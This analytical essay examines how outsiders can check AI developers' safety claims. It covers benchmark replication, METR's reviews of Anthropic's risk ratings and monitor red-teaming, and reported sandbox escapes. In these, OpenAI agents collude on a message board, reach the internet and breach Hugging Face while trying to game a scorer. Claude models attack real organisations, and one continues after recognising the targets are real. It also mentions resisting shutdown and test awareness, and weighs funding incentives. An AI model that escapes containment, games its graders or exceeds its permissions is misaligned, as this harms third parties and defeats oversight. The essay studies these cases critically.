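The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts by averaging (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave rain a 10% chance scores 0.01 if the day is dry and 0.81 if it rains.

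Developers mostly rate catastrophic risks in words, which leaves no probability to put into the formula. In his review of Anthropic's August risk report, Mowshowitz wrote that no strict definition distinguishes "very low", "low" and "medium". One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 50.

Numerical risk estimates would be of limited help because the events are so rare. If one company puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per reporting period and another puts it at 0.1%, their Brier scores after a quiet period are 0.0001 and 0.000001, so both look almost perfect. If 1% were correct and the company published three reports a year, it would take about a century to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe.

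Sabotage by a model is even harder to score. In its February report, Anthropic described it as tampering that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by 50%. Even if a model did this, nobody could observe the increase directly.

Outsiders therefore have to check the claims that support a rating, such as benchmark scores, statements that a filter was running, and assumptions that a model could not reach the internet.

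### Benchmark scores that outsiders repeated

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked the scores developers reported on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each developer, it chose the best performer among the models it had tested.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
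| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Epoch found that none of the differences was larger than chance would explain. The p-values ranged from 0.32 to 0.95, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

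The test could have missed slight inflation. Epoch's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so only a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points would have been significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. The developers may have reported their luckier runs or prompted their models slightly better than Epoch did, but they did not inflate their scores by much.

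A company's honesty about its capability scores is weak evidence that it is honest about its safety scores. Anyone with access to a model can repeat the GPQA benchmark cheaply, so a company that inflated its result would soon be caught. But an outsider may need private prompts, a version of the model without safeguards, or the company's internal logs to repeat a safety test.

A developer wants a high score on GPQA, but a low score is more convenient on a test of dangerous abilities, and weak elicitation is enough to produce one.

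### Outside checks on safety evidence

METR has had more access to safety evidence than most outsiders. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the "very low" rating its February report gave to the risk from automated research and development.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and noted that in earlier research it had found it hard to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. The review weakens Anthropic's argument more than its conclusion, because a poorly supported rating can still be correct.

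METR published two versions of the review. The original assesses the report as METR first received it, and the later version allows for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommends the original. A reader who saw only the later version would not learn how good the argument was before criticism, when Anthropic first relied on it.

A METR staff member also tested Anthropic's internal monitoring system by looking for ways to defeat it. The system uses Claude models to search records of what other Claude models do inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, the tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic had missed, but none as severe as those it already knew about. Mowshowitz at first found this reassuring and then changed his mind, presumably because it meant that Anthropic already knew of something worse.

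Anthropic found that the system's second filtering stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining cases by hand each week.

Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The text was unclear about how much of the monitoring system Anthropic had tested, and three days later Anthropic revised it to make clear that testers had attacked one key component, not the whole system.

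### OpenAI's sandbox

When developers measure a model's hacking ability, they switch off some of its safeguards and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to prevent harm. OpenAI described its sandboxes in a technical report on the July 2026 incident. The company gave its agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, a working computer but no direct connection to the public internet. The agents could install software only through a server inside the company. In most tests, OpenAI also intended them to work separately.

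Both protections failed in May, two months before the attack. Agents began leaving notes for one another on the software server, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about the same time. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After the server crashed, responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

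By the next day, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about unusual activity on its systems. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

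Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI and METR explained the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI named agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI described this belief too, so the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better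 would not stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It said the leaders handling the 5 July incident had not known about the message board or understood why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

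OpenAI also attributed the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own figures make this less convincing. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The same combination had occurred in May, when agents that could not complete their tasks looked for ways around their restrictions and left notes asking other agents for help.

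METR's investigation cannot settle how well OpenAI handled the warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation's scope to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the events in May. METR also did not examine OpenAI's internal investigation or see the company's technical report before publication.

The incident showed that OpenAI had been wrong to believe that the sandbox would contain the agents and that the repairs made by 7 July were good enough. In Moore and Healy's terms, OpenAI had overestimated its safeguards. Both were internal judgements, and the incident did not disprove a published risk rating.

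### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, so nobody at Anthropic had noticed them for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed either.

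Anthropic believed the test environments were offline and told Claude so in the instructions. The environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided them. Claude's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

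Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before testing, watched the logs during the tests, and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

This defence is reasonable for the early part of each run, when Claude had little reason to doubt its instructions. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wanted. It hoped the newest model's decision to stop was a sign of progress, but warned against drawing firm conclusions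 from three uncontrolled incidents.

Anthropic searched 141,006 runs because internet access was possible in them, but it did not say how many had an open connection. Some critics have misread this number. Mowshowitz, for example, wrote that the AI had open, unintended internet access 141,006 times. Six in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 23,500, but the rate among runs that were online could be much higher. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked which models, tests and dates the figure covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

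Both companies conceded these failures but made a new claim, that the safeguards on their public products would have helped. Anthropic said its safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

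These claims are plausible, since both companies had deliberately tested their models without the usual protections. But a reviewer that catches an attack its developer already understands may miss a different one. Checking OpenAI's claims was also outside the scope of METR's investigation.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic described the risk from misaligned models as "very low" for more than nine months before raising its rating to "low" in a risk report published on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. The company used almost the same words in February 2026 and still said "very low" in its July system card for Claude Opus 5.

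Anthropic raised the rating because the cybersecurity disclosures had made it less certain. But it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A calibrated forecaster might do the same after learning that her evidence was less reliable than she had thought, even if her best guess had barely changed.

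Mowshowitz doubted that the arguments in Anthropic's report had ever supported its overall risk rating of "very low". One of the report's eight claims rates the risk of engineered misalignment, which someone causes on purpose, as "low", and the overall risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that it rated only misalignment that arises by accident, but then its headline rating would leave out a risk at least as large as the one it covers. Mowshowitz was inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

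Anthropic's staff also disagreed about raising the rating. The company had given an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented what Anthropic knew. The resulting review, quoted by The Next Web, described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company" and one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports".

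Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said it would have addressed two of them in more detail with more time. A Claude model is not an independent judge of a report about Claude models. Still, Anthropic published criticism it could have left out, which does not fit a simple account of strategic misreporting.

Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

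### Filters that were not running

Anthropic also used the August report to correct a rating from February, and this is better evidence of overconfidence. In February, it rated the risk of its models helping someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", relying partly on classifiers that block dangerous answers. But The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers.

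About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors did the vetting, and many of them had no screening that could have stopped even someone seeking a known weapon. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer.

Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low". It changed its mind about misalignment after new disclosures, but in this case the filters were already off when it wrote the February report. The company had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so it was too sure of something its own engineers could have checked.

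The gap seems to have caused little harm. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Still, one of Anthropic's reasons for confidence had been false, and the company concluded that there were more likely to be "other, similar issues unknown to us".

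Some contractors had already exploited a flaw on the same platforms to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Mowshowitz lists further failures from the August report, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. He asks how Anthropic can be sure it would notice dangerous conduct when it found its own three breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The breaches happened in an outside company's test environments, so they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic monitors its models' everyday work. Still, they give readers a reason to ask for test results when a company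 says it would notice dangerous conduct.

### How many failures to expect

A calibrated developer will sometimes be wrong. A company that makes 200 checkable safety claims in a year, and is 95% sure of each, should expect ten to be false. If only two were false, it would have been too cautious. If it was 99.9% sure of each claim, it should expect one false claim every five years, and the chance of two or more in a single year would be about 2%. Developers do not publish these counts or confidence levels, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given number of false claims shows overconfidence.

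The number of failures also depends on how one counts them. Anthropic's six runs all resulted from the same mistaken belief that the test environments were offline, so they are closer to one false claim than to six.

Critics who collect only incidents will find it harder to judge how often safety measures such as sandboxes fail, because the successes aren't reported. Anthropic gives a similar warning on its Alignment Science blog about its automated searches for bad behaviour. The searches deliberately look for interesting failures, so the company advises caution about how often these seem to occur.

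But selection can also hide failures. Nobody noticed Anthropic's breaches for months, and developers have been slow to disclose some other incidents. A fairer study would choose the claims before anyone knew the results, for example by listing every statement about isolation in a year's system cards and then checking them all.

Anthropic corrected its February weapons rating, its account of how it had tested its monitoring, and its belief that the tests were offline. All three corrections made its models look less safe than it had first said. Honest mistakes would tend to go in both directions, so the direction of these errors is more informative than their number. But three corrections are too few to establish a pattern, and a company has less reason to announce that it was too pessimistic.

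Hindsight can make a developer look more careless than it was. The 27 June alert at OpenAI came from a test of hacking ability, so the on-call staff could reasonably have taken the activity for part of the test. This excuse was weaker by 5 July, because responders had evidence that agents controlled a company server. The tests restarted two days later, a decision that resembles NASA's handling of the O-rings before the Challenger accident. OpenAI's account also suggests poor communication, since the team that noticed the message board in May was different from the team that handled the problem in July. Hindsight is less likely to make Anthropic look unfairly careless, because someone could have checked the internet connection before the first test.

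Developers can also err towards caution. Anthropic's August rating may be an example, since the company chose a higher risk level than it thought its arguments required. In May 2025 it applied stronger biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, Axios reported, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Nobody has shown that any of these decisions was unnecessary. When a company withholds a harmless model, no accident exposes the mistake, so someone would have to test the model later to discover it. A developer that was too cautious as often as it was too confident would therefore seem overconfident to anyone judging it by its known mistakes.

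## How the need for money bears on what is said about risk

In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.6 billion and spent $7.33 billion on computing alone, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. A developer in that position can't train its next model without outside funding. Its funders all have an interest in what it says about risk, but their interests differ.

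### Who pays and what they want to hear

| Source of money | Why a developer might play risk down | Why it might play risk up |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Businesses avoid products that they expect to misbehave | A model that can attack computers can also help defend them |
| Investors | Danger can bring lawsuits, delays or a ban | A dangerous model sounds powerful |
| Governments | Alarm can lead to strict rules or lost contracts | Strict rules may keep out smaller competitors |
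| Donors | They may stop giving to a project that looks reckless | They give more when a disaster seems likely |
| Staff with shares | Bad news can lower the share price | Some joined to reduce the danger and want the company to admit it |

Customers mostly push developers to release models quickly. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that, according to a draft of Anthropic's share prospectus, new models drive usage and therefore revenue, so the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and NDTV Profit notes that many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract. Customers care mainly about safety failures that would hurt them, such as an agent deleting a database. A bank choosing a coding assistant has little reason to pay extra for safeguards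 that make a pandemic less likely.

Ordinary investors have less direct power over Anthropic than over most companies. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a trust elects most of the board. But investors can sell their shares or refuse to buy more, which matters because Anthropic may need to raise money again. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission against its shareholders' interests.

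Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside its public offering in November 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) points out that several of them sell the chips and cloud services that Anthropic would need as it grew. If a safety scare slowed Anthropic down, these suppliers could lose money on both their shares and their sales.

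Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the motive of personal wealth, but founders may still want the shares they give away to be worth as much as possible. Staff can also counter these financial motives. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that people who came to work on safety may stop trusting its leaders if the company seems to neglect safety.

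OpenAI relied mainly on donors in its early years. It began in 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, but later said it had received only about $130 million of that. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation and dropped the limit. By autumn 2026 it was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Donors worried about AI presumably wanted to hear that OpenAI took the danger seriously, while investors also needed to believe that the danger would not stop it from selling its products. This history shows that OpenAI's incentives changed, but not that the change altered any particular safety claim.

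### How much a reassuring statement is worth

Readers can allow for a developer's incentives by asking how likely the developer would be to say the same thing if its model were unsafe. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a model is safe. The developer would call it safe 95% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't.

Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe, and the developer calls 760 of them safe. It also calls 120 of the 200 unsafe models safe. So when the developer calls a model safe, it is right in 760 of 880 cases, and its statement raises the reader's confidence only from 80% to 86%.

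Suppose an independent checker also passes 95% of the safe models but only 10% of the unsafe ones. It passes 760 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, so a pass raises the reader's confidence that a model is safe to 97%. The checker's pass is stronger evidence than the developer's because the checker passes fewer unsafe models.

| What the reader learns | Chance if the model is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Reader's new belief that it is safe |
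|---|---|---|---|
| The developer calls it safe | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| The checker passes it | 95% | 10% | 97% |
| The developer calls it dangerous | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| A developer that profits from alarm calls it dangerous | 30% | 40% | 75% |

The developer could have a 60% false-pass rate without lying, because of weak elicitation, a vague threshold, or motivated reasoning by sincere staff.

A warning from a developer that would rather reassure people is strong evidence of danger. In the third row, it lowers the reader's confidence that a model is safe from 80% to 33%. But if the developer also gains from alarming people, and so calls 30% of its safe models dangerous, a warning lowers that confidence only to 75%. The extra false alarms also make its reassurances less informative, because it now calls only 70% of its safe models safe. A reader who hears "safe" from this developer should be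 82% sure, up from 80%.

These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI developer. Researchers have measured how funding affects reported conclusions in medicine.

### What happened in drug trials

The largest body of evidence on sponsorship comes from research on drugs and medical devices. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-funded studies with studies funded by others. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

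Industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions favourable to the sponsor's product 1.34 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies favoured a product, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked.

Research quality, by standard measures, did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most measures, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). A sponsor can run a careful trial and still choose a weak competing drug for the comparison. Companies may also pay for trials mainly of products they already expect to work, which would explain some of the difference.

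More recent studies have mixed findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with industry funding and found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions in 67 trials of infant formula. Conclusions were positive in 80% of the industry-sponsored trials and 64% of the independently funded ones, but only 11 trials were clearly independent, so the review could easily have missed a real difference.

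The drug studies most relevant to AI safety claims are those that report harms, and the evidence on how funding affects them is poor. Cochrane found only four papers that compared harm results in sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies reported favourable harm results 1.37 times as often, but the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the true rate could be about a third lower than in other studies or almost three times as high. The review gives good reason to think that funding affects claims that a product works, but too little evidence to tell whether it affects claims that a product is safe.

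The effect could be larger in AI, because regulators review drug trials before a company can sell the product, while an AI developer designs many of its own tests and interprets the results. But some AI safety claims are easier to check than claims about a drug's side effects, since thousands of users can try to jailbreak a model on the day of its release.

One of Cochrane's findings applies more directly to AI developers. In sponsored studies, the written conclusions matched the results less often than in other studies (ratio 0.83). Stein-Perlman similarly complained that AI developers published worrying scores and then concluded that their models were safe. Readers of a system card should therefore compare its summary with its results.

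### What Anthropic told different audiences

Comparing what a developer tells different audiences can show whether it adjusts its account of risk to suit them. Anthropic's share offering allowed such a comparison. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Reuters saw a draft in September, and Anthropic published the S-1 on 26 October.

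Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it act with too much autonomy. The company reported that, in tests, models had tried to resist shutdown and had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It also doubted that it could buy enough insurance against a catastrophe, since even the entire industry might be unable to cover one.

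The length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence of how worried the company is. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus, but they have a weaker case if it warned them. An extra page of warnings costs the company almost nothing, so its lawyers have good reason to add one. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

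SpaceX, which owns xAI and is subject to the same law, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in its June listing prospectus to risks, or 14%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so one would expect it to write less about AI. The wording of Anthropic's warning is more unusual than its length. Inc. Russia reported that journalists who searched SEC records found no earlier corporate filing that mentioned existential risks to humanity.

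Anthropic described evaluation awareness to several audiences, which allows a closer comparison. In the September draft, it told investors that the problem "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". NDTV Profit's account of the filing in November also mentions models that behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test.

Anthropic gave safety specialists more detail. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that models might recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared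 with 36% for Opus 5.5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objected that the card barely estimates how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. So investors got a plain admission, and safety specialists got a measurement that lacked its most useful part. But the two accounts don't contradict each other.

Anthropic also courts business customers by emphasising its concern for safety, according to an Associated Press article in Mint. The founders told prospective shareholders that Anthropic exists largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers", and presented the share offering as a step toward reducing the danger. According to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the filing calls the mission a competitive advantage in hiring.

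Critics disagree about whether Anthropic's prospectus overstated or understated the danger. Michael Hiltzik thought that Anthropic had made a remarkable effort to warn investors it was playing with fire (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and trying to sound like a normal business. Both could be right, because Hiltzik compared the filing with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compared it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere.

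Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, is one example of what Mowshowitz had in mind. In September he estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The State of AI quotes him as writing that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The S-1 warnings that journalists quoted include no such probability.

This doesn't prove that Anthropic misled investors. Hubinger gave a personal estimate for all AI over ten years, while Anthropic's August rating of "low" covered the risk from its own models, and the prospectus warned about advanced AI in general. Still, an investor who read only "could pose" might not guess that a senior employee put the chance above one in ten.

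Anthropic's statements about slowing down are harder to reconcile. Mowshowitz understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, though it would let outside evaluators work inside the company. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

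The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant only that each model must pass the company's own safety checks and if the filing was about slowing the whole field. But a reader of his message could reasonably expect more than those checks. The message also appeared after investors had bought their shares at the offer price, so it could not have discouraged them from buying.

### What the share offering showed

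Anthropic's share offering was the largest on record, despite the company's warnings. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, raising $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees. By the fourth day of Anthropic's investor presentations, orders had reached about six times the number of shares then on offer. The shares closed 17% above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading.

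Investors could have believed the warnings and still bought shares. If an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, the expected value of Anthropic's shares falls by a tenth, but so does that of government bonds and every other investment, because none would be worth anything after an extinction. The risk therefore gives the investor no reason to prefer another investment. Mowshowitz made a similar point, that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

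The risk of a smaller disaster that bankrupted only Anthropic, or of a safety pause that made the company lose its lead, would be a good reason to avoid the shares. Investors may have thought these outcomes unlikely, or thought the possible profits made up for them. The offering can't show which, because nobody can observe how much Anthropic would have raised without the warnings.

Before the offering, investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, according to The Paypers. The first cut followed a briefing on the company's finances, and the second followed a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies. Anthropic published its risk factors between early October and the second cut, so they might have contributed, but investors had more obvious reasons to lower their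 estimates.

An earlier episode gives a better idea of which warnings worry investors. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Over the next two trading days, the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion as traders worried that companies would buy fewer chips. Hindustan Times reported that shares recovered after Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stressed that their companies would not cut investment. Enthusiasm for a new Meta product also helped.

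Investors seem to have reacted more to the prospect of lower spending than to the danger. If so, a developer can warn about extinction without hurting its share price much, as long as it doesn't promise to spend less. That would give it a reason to issue dramatic warnings while keeping any commitment to slow down vague.

### Computing bills and safety spending

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Anthropic had about $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases at the end of September, almost all for computing. It must pay about $70.7 billion of this within a year. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic therefore needs its revenue to keep growing to cover these bills and salaries from sales.

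Much of this spending is hard to cancel. The September draft listed commitments of at least $518 billion, and Inc. Russia reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of that amount whether or not it uses the computers. Its deal with SpaceX's AI business alone could cost about $3.1 billion a month, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* in the Hindustan Times. Concluding that a model is too dangerous to sell would therefore be expensive, because Anthropic would lose the revenue from that model and still owe most of the money.

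Anthropic could probably still afford to pause training for several months, but it would find it much harder to stop for several years. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and expected to receive another $104.8 billion from the offering and the sale of shares to technology companies. During a pause, it could also use its computers to serve customers with existing models.

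Anthropic has only partly disclosed what it spends on safety. It said that safety work received 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development during a sample week in July. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* adds that the share was 12% for research and development driven by AI. The draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending and described the returns on it as unclear.

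The 6% figure is weak evidence of how much Anthropic cares about safety. It covers one week and depends on what the company counts as safety work. Some safety work, such as reading transcripts or trying to break into a system, needs many staff hours and little computing. The figure would be more useful if Anthropic published it regularly using a fixed definition, because readers could then see whether the share falls as the company's computing grows.

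### The charge that warnings are marketing

Some critics think developers exaggerate danger to make their products seem powerful. This accusation dates to at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Caltech and Nvidia, accused the company of hyping the model, spreading fear and making it harder for other scientists to reproduce the work. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

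OpenAI set up its for-profit arm a month after announcing GPT-2, so the publicity was convenient. Its caution about releasing the full model also looked excessive in hindsight. But OpenAI may have sincerely misjudged the risk, and the delay gave researchers time to look for problems.

The same suspicion applies to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, but later evidence gives the company's warning more support. Epoch AI's Luke Emberson found that notable organisations disclosed about 2,500 serious software vulnerabilities in July, roughly five times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of the increase probably came from people searching harder after Anthropic's announcement, and other companies' models may have contributed. But if Mythos Preview's abilities had been mostly hype, disclosures probably would not have risen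 this much.

An accurate warning can also be good marketing. The State of AI argues that existential risk was for years an "unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", because it set the company apart from competitors and did it little harm. On this view, the warnings became more serious once Anthropic had to put them in an SEC filing. This is only partly true, because the law punishes a company much more readily for leaving out a risk than for exaggerating one. The filing is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

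Other critics point to timing. Shortly after submitting its draft prospectus in June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, as The Decoder reported. An analysis from Fudan University says this led outside observers to connect the company's safety campaign with its valuation. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, uses similar timing to make the opposite complaint, that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the same month it raised $30 billion. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a company that is constantly raising money will do almost everything close to a funding round.

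SpaceX, which owns an AI developer but has never sold itself as a safety company, is a rough comparison. It raised roughly $75 billion in June with far fewer pages about risk, and one of its most closely watched warnings was that Elon Musk did not work there full-time. So a company with an AI developer can raise a huge sum without frightening anyone about AI. But SpaceX's other businesses also attracted investors, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's warnings had no commercial value.

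Critics also accuse developers of wanting rules that would hurt their competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. After the calls for caution in September 2026, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the largest developers were creating "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones. He also thought they were trying to win over investors before their share offerings.

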